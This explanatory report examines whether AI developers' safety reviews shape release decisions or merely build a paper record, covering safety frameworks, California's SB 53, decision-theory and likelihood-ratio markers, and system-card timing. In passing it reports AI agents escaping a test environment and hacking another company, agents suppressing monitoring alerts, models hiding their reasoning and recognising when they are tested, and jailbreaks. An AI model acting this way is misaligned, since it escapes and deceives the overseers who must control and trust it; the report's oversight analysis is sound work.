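# Observable markers that an AI developer's safety review drives decisions or only builds a record

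## What is an AI developer's safety review, and what could it be for?

In a safety review, an AI developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and settles the terms of release. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk of a model with a dangerous ability, such as limits on who may use it or software that monitors for misuse. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a report called a system card, or model card at some companies, which covers the model's capabilities, the tests, the risks and the safeguards.

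Outsiders can read the system card, but they do not see the meeting where the company decided on the release. A thorough card is equally compatible with a review that shaped the decision and one that the company ran after making up its mind.

### From internal testing to release

The review of Astra, a model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2026, illustrates the steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for that review. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. Such policies are now common. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

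OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The results go into an internal paper, the Capabilities Report. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order "deep dives", which may include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. A second internal paper, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk.

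Both papers go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It cannot block a decision, and the framework states that it has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A safety committee of the board can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

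OpenAI said in August that Astra might reach the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that it had. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made Astra less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests, added monitoring, and planned to offer the model to a limited group first. Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees safety work, acknowledged that the measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". AFP gave 3 September as the start of the rollout to selected customers.

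The process has since moved earlier in a model's life. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to pass from each stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company describes the full version, a "safety case" like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

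Outside testers take part on terms they agree with the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Apollo, which will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, has published its conditions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as an employee.

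Developers publish only a small part of this paperwork. The public sees the safety framework, which applies to every model, and the system card, which covers one. Some developers also publish a risk report, which assesses the danger from their models and safeguards taken together; Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, builds its current policy around such reports. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publish its test results and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It also commits the company to document what the Safety Advisory Group decided and why. That record would best show how much the review mattered, but it is kept inside the company, where employees may ask for a summary.

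### The if-then rule

A safety framework is built around a conditional promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of a dangerous ability, the developer will strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the company must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens up a new route to severe harm, and the company must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

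One example is the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra met. A model reaches it if, with tools but without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

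This process is only partly mechanical, because test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed the line. The framework leaves that to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The halt lasts until OpenAI itself has specified a standard. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. These terms are from the April 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

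None of these clauses is unreasonable, and a rule with no room for judgement would probably be a bad one. But because of them, readers cannot tell from a framework's text how firmly it binds the people who apply it.

### Two things a review can be for

A decision-driving review is one whose findings could change whether, when or how the developer releases a model. A record-building review documents the care the developer took, but its findings would not change the release. Suppose cyber tests come back much worse than expected a week before launch. A decision-driving review would lead the developer to delay the launch, give fewer people access or withhold the model entirely. If the review only builds a record, the developer would launch as planned and describe the results in the system card.

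Most real reviews presumably fall somewhere between these two extremes. A review may strongly influence how a company releases a model (which filters it uses, which customers get access first) but have almost no influence on whether the company releases it. OpenAI's framework leans towards influencing how models are released. Its Safety Advisory Group is to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That wording could reflect sensible engineering, or it could be a sign that the reviewers have less power than the people who want to release the model.

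A single document can also serve both purposes. OpenAI has a second policy alongside the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. Under this policy, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it writes down a justification whenever it accepts a risk. The same written justification could be the argument that persuaded the person who decided or just a note for the file.

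A safety review that drives decisions can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell test settings apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A company could act faithfully on every finding of its review and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger.

### Why a company might want a record

The most obvious reason is legal defence. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. In response, a spokesman pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A record can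 also be used against the company that keeps it. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The allegations are untested in court, but a company's lawyers will care what its safety documents contain, whether or not its engineers act on them.

Regulators are another audience. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework exists to explain how the company fulfils its regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents set different thresholds for harm. Severe harm in the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework, following California law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in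 losses.

Business customers commonly ask their suppliers for evidence of good practice, and the governance framework cites several international security standards and an outside audit scheme, SOC 2. Reputation is another motive. OpenAI presents its accountability measures as a way for the public, governments and other developers to trust that it follows its policy, and it linked the November agreements with outside evaluators to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact it signed in September. These motives are respectable, but they create a problem for outside readers, because each would lead a developer to produce a careful-looking document even if the findings had no effect on the decision.

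In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because others expect them, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources. When the procedures get in the way of daily work, the organisation formally keeps them but does the work some other way. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Everyone involved may act in good faith, but people avoid looking too closely at whether the procedure has any effect. One of their examples is a hospital that measures its success by whether it treats patients rather than whether it cures them.

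### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish a safety framework. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. The Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

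The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including defining its thresholds and reviewing its risk assessments as part of the decision to deploy. The Act sets no capability threshold of its own, but it requires developers to follow the rules they write for themselves.

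A weakness of this arrangement is that vague promises from a developer give the state much less to enforce than strict and precise ones. OpenAI's governance framework sets out three tiers of danger each for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". That may well be an honest account of the science, but it leaves OpenAI with few commitments on manipulation that it could break.

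Large developers must also publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their framework, but the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Well-kept records are the natural way to prove good faith. The attorney general enforces the Act, and according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The Act also has rules on when the report must appear, revisions to frameworks, and whistleblowers.

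*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's statute, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's equivalent is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories also write their own safety frameworks. They give the full version to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, which for OpenAI is again the Frontier Governance Framework.

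When publication was voluntary, a company revealed something about itself just by publishing a system card. Now California requires every large developer it covers to publish the same information, whatever role the developer's review plays, so outside readers have to look for evidence in the details. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, already tracks what AI developers promise in their safety policies, how those policies change and whether the companies keep to them.

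A marker, in what follows, is a publicly checkable feature that is more common with one kind of review than with the other. There are five candidates:

1. The date of the system card, set against the date on which people could first use the model.
2. Whether the developer fixed its capability thresholds before it knew the test results.
3. Any trace in the published record that someone involved in the review disagreed.
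4. Whether an adverse finding, meaning a result that counts against releasing the model as planned, has ever stopped, delayed or changed a release.
5. The share of a system card that the developer carried over from earlier ones.

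## How can an outsider tell what a review is for without seeing inside the company?

A review drives a release decision to the extent that a favourable finding makes release more likely than an adverse finding would. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

Influence = P(release | favourable finding) − P(release | adverse finding)

"Release" here means release on the planned date and terms, so a delay or a restriction on access counts as a change. Suppose one company releases as planned after 95% of its favourable findings and 15% of its adverse ones. The difference, 80 percentage points, is its review's influence. If another company releases as planned after 95% of favourable findings and 93% of adverse ones, its review has an influence of 2 points and serves almost entirely to build a record.

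The comparison only works if nothing else differs between the two cases. A model that does badly on safety tests may also be a disappointing product, and a company that shelves it for commercial reasons would show a large gap that the review did not cause. Reviewers who know what management wants could also produce a misleading gap by softening bad results whenever managers have already decided to launch. The only adverse findings on file would then concern models that the company was willing to drop anyway.

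With the minutes of enough release meetings, an insider could try to estimate both probabilities and allow for these problems, but outsiders don't have those minutes.

### What a finding is worth

Decision theory has an older version of the same test. The value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites definitions by Schlaifer, Raiffa and Howard that go back to 1959. A safety test, like a weather forecast, can be wrong, and Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Value of Imperfect Information*, a university lecture, gives a formula for information of this kind. With a limited number of possibilities, it comes to this:

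EVI = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) · max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | z) · U(a, s) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) · U(a, s)

EVI is the expected value of information, *z* is the finding, *a* is an action (launch or delay), *s* is the true state (the model is dangerous or safe), and U(a, s) is how good the outcome is. The part before the minus sign is the expected result of taking the best action after seeing the finding, and the part after it is the expected result of taking the best action without seeing it. If the best action is the same whatever the finding, the two parts are equal and the information is worth nothing.

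The numbers in Doss-Gollin's example about whether to carry an umbrella can also describe a release. Say a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Delaying the launch to fix it costs $5 million, and launching a dangerous model costs $50 million. Without a review, launching has an expected cost of $15 million, so the company delays and pays $5 million.

If the company adds a review that flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, it will get an adverse finding 41% of the time. After an adverse finding, the chance of danger is 66% by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, so the company delays. After a favourable finding, the chance is only 5%, so the company launches, at an expected cost of about $2.5 million. The average cost falls from $5 million to $3.55 million, which makes the review worth $1.45 million. A perfect review would be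 worth $3.5 million.

Those figures assume that the company pays the whole cost of a disaster. Suppose most of the harm falls on other people and the company's own share is $5 million. Even after an adverse finding, launching now would cost the company an expected $3.3 million, less than delay would. The company would launch regardless of the findings, so the review is worth nothing to it. With these numbers, the findings affect the decision only if the company's own loss from a disaster is between about $7.6 million and $98 million. The company always launches if the loss is smaller and always delays if it is larger. A company could therefore run an accurate review in good faith and still have no financial reason to act on it.

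The formula also assumes that people make the best possible use of what they learn, an assumption that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) states explicitly. A company that ignores a good review gets none of the calculated benefit. The formula doesn't include any value a record may have in court or in a sales meeting.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply this reasoning to companies that keep evaluating AI systems already in use. They show that if a company fixes its repair schedule in advance, it gains nothing from evaluation and loses the money it spends on it. They conclude that one cannot judge the budget for evaluation separately from the budget for acting on the results.

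Zhang and Esposito studied a company that uses an AI agent to conduct job interviews. Between late March and August 2026, its reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in batches about two weeks apart. Over the same months, its engineers made three logged changes to the live agent's behaviour, with none between 12 April and 16 July. The agent's scores improved, but Zhang and Esposito had no unevaluated agent to compare it with, so they could not say whether the evaluations were the cause. Similarly, if an AI developer's launch date is immovable, its safety review cannot change the timing, though it might still change the safeguards.

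*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluation designers to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they start building it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not explain in their published reports what result would have changed their minds. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI judged it to be just short of the danger threshold but did not explain what score would have crossed it.

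In June 2025, Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to affect the companies' decisions much. Some developers have since held models back and cited safety. But his complaint about the reports still matters, because a developer that cannot name a result that would stop a launch may not have one in mind.

### Why outsiders rarely see the adverse case

An outsider would need to know what happens after adverse findings to measure a review's influence. System cards are poor evidence of this, because developers normally publish them only for models they release. One company might review ten models, get adverse findings on three, shelve those three and publish cards for the other seven. A rival might review seven models with tests that could never produce an adverse finding, then release them all with cards. The public would see seven reassuring cards from each company.

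Confidentiality also limits what outside testers can reveal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside testers working inside the companies ("embedded evaluators") could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

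Some bad news reaches the public through leaks. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), written for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, they described internal models that hid how they reached their answers, and some insiders argued that new training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Leaks like these are good evidence that people inside are worried, but much weaker evidence of what a particular review found or whether anyone acted on it.

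Even a public halt can be hard to interpret. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's September decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. That looks like a review changing a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no security or safety risk had prompted it. If so, the delay shows that Anthropic will postpone training for the sake of safety, but not how it responds to an adverse finding.

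### How far one marker should move a reader

Outsiders seldom see the two probabilities in the formal test, so they have to infer what a review is for from markers. A marker's strength is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the marker if the review drives decisions divided by the probability of seeing it if the review only builds a record. A ratio above 1 suggests that the review drives decisions, a ratio below 1 suggests that it only builds a record, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

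To use the ratio, a reader multiplies it by the odds they started with:

Odds after seeing the marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer's review drives its decisions. The developer then publishes a system card after releasing a model. Later, the reader learns that a review at the same developer stopped a different release.

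| What the reader learns | Probability if the review drives decisions | Probability if it only builds a record | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability of a decision-driving review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| The report was late | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| A review stopped a release | 30% | 2% | 15 | about 79% |

One strong marker can outweigh a weaker one that points the other way. The late report changes even odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The stopped release then multiplies those odds by 15, giving 15 to 4, or about 79%.

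The absence of a marker is also evidence, though often weaker. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that a review drives decisions. If a report comes out on time 90% of the time under a decision-driving review and 60% under a record-building one, an on-time report raises that probability only to 60%. If the chance that the reader knows of no stopped release is 70% under the first kind of review and 98% under the second, knowing of none lowers the probability from 50% to about 42%, while knowing of one would raise it to about 94%. A single clear refusal is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one, although the evidence from a long run of reviews without a refusal would add up.

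The final probability of 79% depends heavily on the 2% estimate of how often a developer whose review only builds a record still appears to stop a release because of it. A company might drop a model for commercial reasons and describe the decision as a safety measure. If that happened often enough to raise the 2% to 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 15 to 3 and the final probability from 79% to 43%. Readers who disagree about a developer may agree on every public fact and differ only in their estimate of a rate like this one.

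Likelihood ratios can also change over time. For companies covered by California's law, the mere existence of a system card now probably has a ratio close to 1. The ratios for other markers could also move toward 1 if developers learn that outsiders look for them. A marker stays informative only while it is harder to produce for companies whose reviews have no influence than for those whose reviews do. A stopped release should be harder to imitate than a paragraph about internal debate because it costs the company revenue.

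### Markers with a common cause

The worked example multiplied two ratios, which is valid only if, for each kind of review, seeing one marker does not make the other more or less likely. Markers often share a cause, and multiplying their ratios then counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose a report is late and copies much of its text from an earlier one. If heavy copying occurs in 20% of reports from decision-driving reviews and 50% of reports from record-building ones, the likelihood ratio for copying is 0.4. Multiplying this by the 0.25 for lateness gives 0.1, which would lower a reader's estimate of the probability that the review drives decisions from 50% to about 9%.

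But perhaps both markers come from a rushed team. Say that 80% of late reports contain heavy copying, whichever kind of review produced them. Once the reader knows that a report was late, the copying adds nothing. The reader should compare the probability of seeing both markers together under each kind of review:

- If the review drives decisions: 10% × 80% = 8%
- If the review only builds a record: 40% × 80% = 32%

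The ratio is 8 to 32, or 0.25, the same as for lateness alone. The correct answer is 20%, so multiplying the separate ratios would have made the reader far too confident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* raises a similar problem for people who combine an AI system's advice with their own judgement. The value of the two sources together can differ from the sum of their separate values. The same caution applies to several reports from one developer, because ten cards that the same team wrote from the same template are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

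### Reviews that cannot find problems and reviews that nobody acts on

The formal test measures how a company responds to findings, but not whether the review could have produced an adverse finding. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied how safety work before major accidents had failed to alert anyone. They use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

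Their definition has three elements:

1. Someone carries out a specific safety activity at a particular time.
2. People intend the activity to provide new information about safety, or believe that it does.
3. The organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result.

A safety poster campaign does not normally qualify, because nobody expects to learn anything from it. A test that was never run does not qualify either. The beliefs that count are those that influence the organisation's key decision-makers, who often did not run the tests themselves. At an AI developer, the test team could be alarmed while the executive who approves the launch remains as confident as before.

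Rae and Alexander infer beliefs mainly from what people did, because witnesses who testify after an accident tend to reconcile what they thought before it with what they know now. The method requires behaviour that fits one belief and conflicts with the alternative, and evidence that researchers can get. It also assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, which rules out wilful negligence. This is a serious limitation when judging a company. If a developer launches a model after an alarming test, an outsider cannot tell from the launch alone whether its leaders disbelieved the result or believed it and launched anyway.

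Rae and Alexander distinguish failing to learn of a danger from failing to respond to it. They call an activity "neither blind nor safe" if decision-makers learn of a danger but do not respond effectively. To identify such a case, Rae and Alexander look for later words or actions showing that people had become more aware of the problem. For an AI release, that evidence would mostly be in internal messages and meeting notes.

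A review that misses dangerous models can do as much damage as a company that ignores its review. Suppose one company's review catches 90% of dangerous models, but the company holds back only 5% of the models flagged. A second company holds back 90% of flagged models, but its review catches only 5% of the dangerous ones. If neither company holds back a model after a favourable finding, each stops 4.5% of its dangerous models. Better tests would help the second company but would do very little for the first, where the reviewers need more authority.

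However, the company with the weak review would look excellent on the formal test, because it nearly always acts when its review finds something. Most of the five markers also fail to detect a weak review, because they concern how a developer handles findings.

Some failures fall between these two, as when staff find a problem but the finding changes before it reaches the person who decides. Rae and Alexander describe teams that repeated unfavourable tests until they got a favourable result, and teams that accepted results that would have failed criteria set in advance. They also describe managers who examined bad news more sceptically than good news, and summaries that left out analysts' doubts. In each case an adverse finding can end up on file as a favourable one. This should be harder to do unnoticed if the developer sets thresholds in advance and records who disagreed.

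The definition is hard to apply to a release that has not gone wrong. A sound test of a safe system also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, so unchanged beliefs alone do not show that a review was blind. An outsider would have to know whether the review would have changed minds if the model had been dangerous.

Rae and Alexander acknowledge that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight and that their paper is "not a spotter's guide". They chose four well-documented accidents and did not compare them with projects that ended safely. For everyday safety work, they propose asking how often it leads to significant changes in design or operations. This question is close to the fourth marker, whether an adverse finding has ever changed a release.

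### What a reader can reconstruct from published documents

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined how much of the reasoning behind a release is open to public view. The comparison, published in June, covers eight release documents:

- OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1
- Anthropic's cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4
- Google DeepMind's model card and separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro
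- Meta's safety report for Muse Spark

Samadi asks whether an outside reader can follow the path from evidence to decision. A complete account would identify the model version tested, what the test measured and how, and the threshold that made the result relevant to safety. It would then describe the safeguards that followed, the remaining risk, and the approval process for the release. Few of the documents make all of this equally clear.

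The same gaps recur at all four companies. Readers often see only part of how testers prompted the model and what tools they gave it. They rarely see the exact system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), how the company calibrated its thresholds, or full figures from monitoring after release. Approval records often stay private, as do the full versions of OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports. Meta's report is much more detailed than most, but readers cannot reproduce the company's risk decision from it. Samadi adds that developers have commercial and security reasons for withholding material, so these gaps do not prove bad faith.

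Samadi considers the Claude 4 and Muse Spark documents the strongest. Meta's report sets out the risk before and after safeguards, so a reader can see what the safeguards were supposed to achieve. Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections, known as ASL-3.

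The Claude 4 card also covers a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged to be below the threshold and released without those protections. The two models received different findings and different safeguards, which brings outsiders unusually close to seeing both sides of the formal test. But Anthropic released both, so the comparison is evidence about how it releases a model, not about whether it would withhold one. Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its conclusion about Sonnet 4, and he called the thresholds for at least two of its tests absurd.

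Samadi's comparison is one reader's qualitative judgement of the documents, and a document can be clear even if the review behind it did not affect the decision.

No study appears to have tested the five markers together against what happened inside companies. The closest work scores public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades safety frameworks on several criteria, including whether the developer has defined how it decides whether to release a model. It gave one framework 75% on that criterion, with praise for its three-stage process and a request for more detail on who makes the decisions and when. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on public evidence that they kept their promises, so it cannot distinguish a company that did the work privately from one that did nothing.

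*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) comes closest in method, though it studies what companies write about AI in their annual reports. It classifies a passage as substantive only if the passage names both a specific way harm could occur and a concrete response by the company. A statement such as "we monitor" counts as moderate at best. Similar rules could help separate detailed passages in a system card from boilerplate, but they would not show whether a review had changed the release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI tests, warns that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as evidence that the tests themselves were rigorous.

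## Was the safety report published before or after the model's release?

Timing is the easiest of the five markers to check, because the launch date and the date of the system card are usually public. The gap between them is harder to interpret, because readers can't tell from either date when the developer finished its tests or decided to release.

### Four dates, two of them private

Four dates matter in any release:

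- the day the developer finishes its safety tests
- the day it decides to release the model
- the day people can first use the model
- the day it publishes the system card

A test result can influence the decision to release a model only if it arrives before that decision is final, so the order of testing and deciding matters most. Outsiders normally see only the dates of the model's release and the report's publication.

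Publication dates alone can make the less influential of two safety reviews look better. Suppose one developer finishes testing on 1 June, decides on 5 June to release with extra safeguards, launches on 10 June and publishes its safety report on 30 June. The tests shaped the release, even though the report came out after it. A second developer commits in April to a 10 June launch, finishes testing on 8 June and publishes its report with the model. By the time its results arrived, nobody was going to change the plan.

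If a safety report published on release day is truthful, the results in it existed by launch. A report published after release doesn't show this, because the developer could have run some of the tests while people were already using the model.

"The release" can mean several dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends tracking four milestones for each model: its announcement, access through the developer's own servers, publication of the weights (the files that let others run it themselves), and use by particular groups. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and opened access to it at the same time in July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later. OpenAI published the weights for the largest version of GPT-2, an early model, 264 days after the announcement. A safety report published between those two dates comes after the announcement but before the release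 of the weights, which the developer cannot undo.

A model can also become available twice. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and restored access to it on 1 July.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The table covers ten releases by large American developers. It measures the gap from the day the public or paying customers first had access.

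| Model | Developer | First available | System card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | late March 2025 | mid-April 2025 | about 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | none | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | none of its own found | – |
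| GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | none of its own found | – |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 (date on the report) | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 |

Several of these releases are in the table because somebody complained about them, so the share of late cards is not an industry average.

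The longest argument was over Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The model card that followed was six pages long, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was out, and published it in late June.

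The card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought this suggested that Google had not finished testing, or that it had finished but now held back results until a model reached all its users. Google's statement fits the second explanation, but outsiders had no other evidence for it.

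In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Google also said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered questions about government testing.

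Muse Spark is a closer match for the first developer in the invented example. Kahn (2026) reported its launch on 8 April, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same date for the European market. That day Meta published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post with the main conclusions of its safety report. The report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April. The post refers to the report as though it already existed, so Meta may have published an earlier version at launch, which would make the gap shorter than 20 days.

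Regardless of when the report was published, some of the testing it describes changed the product people received, if Meta's account is accurate. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Meta says it patched most of them in its product before launch.

Other parts are harder to date. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta followed this up and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. It says none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. This analysis could have informed the launch if Meta completed it before 8 April, but after that it could only reassure people about a launch that had already happened.

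Meta's account also describes testing and release in stages, so there was no single day when the tests finished. The company gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the broad launch, after preliminary assessments and with safeguards against chemical and biological misuse switched on. It postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop novel biological weapons until a future deployment called for one.

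Three months later, Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on the day of release. This release was wider than the first because outside developers could build on the new version, whereas Meta had kept the original inside its own products (Fortune, 2026). The delay may have fallen from 20 days to none only because the reporting team had become quicker, so the change is weak evidence that the reviewers had gained influence.

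Publishing some safety material with a major model is now normal in the United States. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviews a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, and observes that most models come with some mix of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards.

The situation in China is very different. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and that only nine models had a result available at or before launch. The developers may have run tests privately. The firm gave no comparable American figures, and its count includes many minor models, so its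 figures cannot be compared directly with the table.

### Testing the companies' reasons

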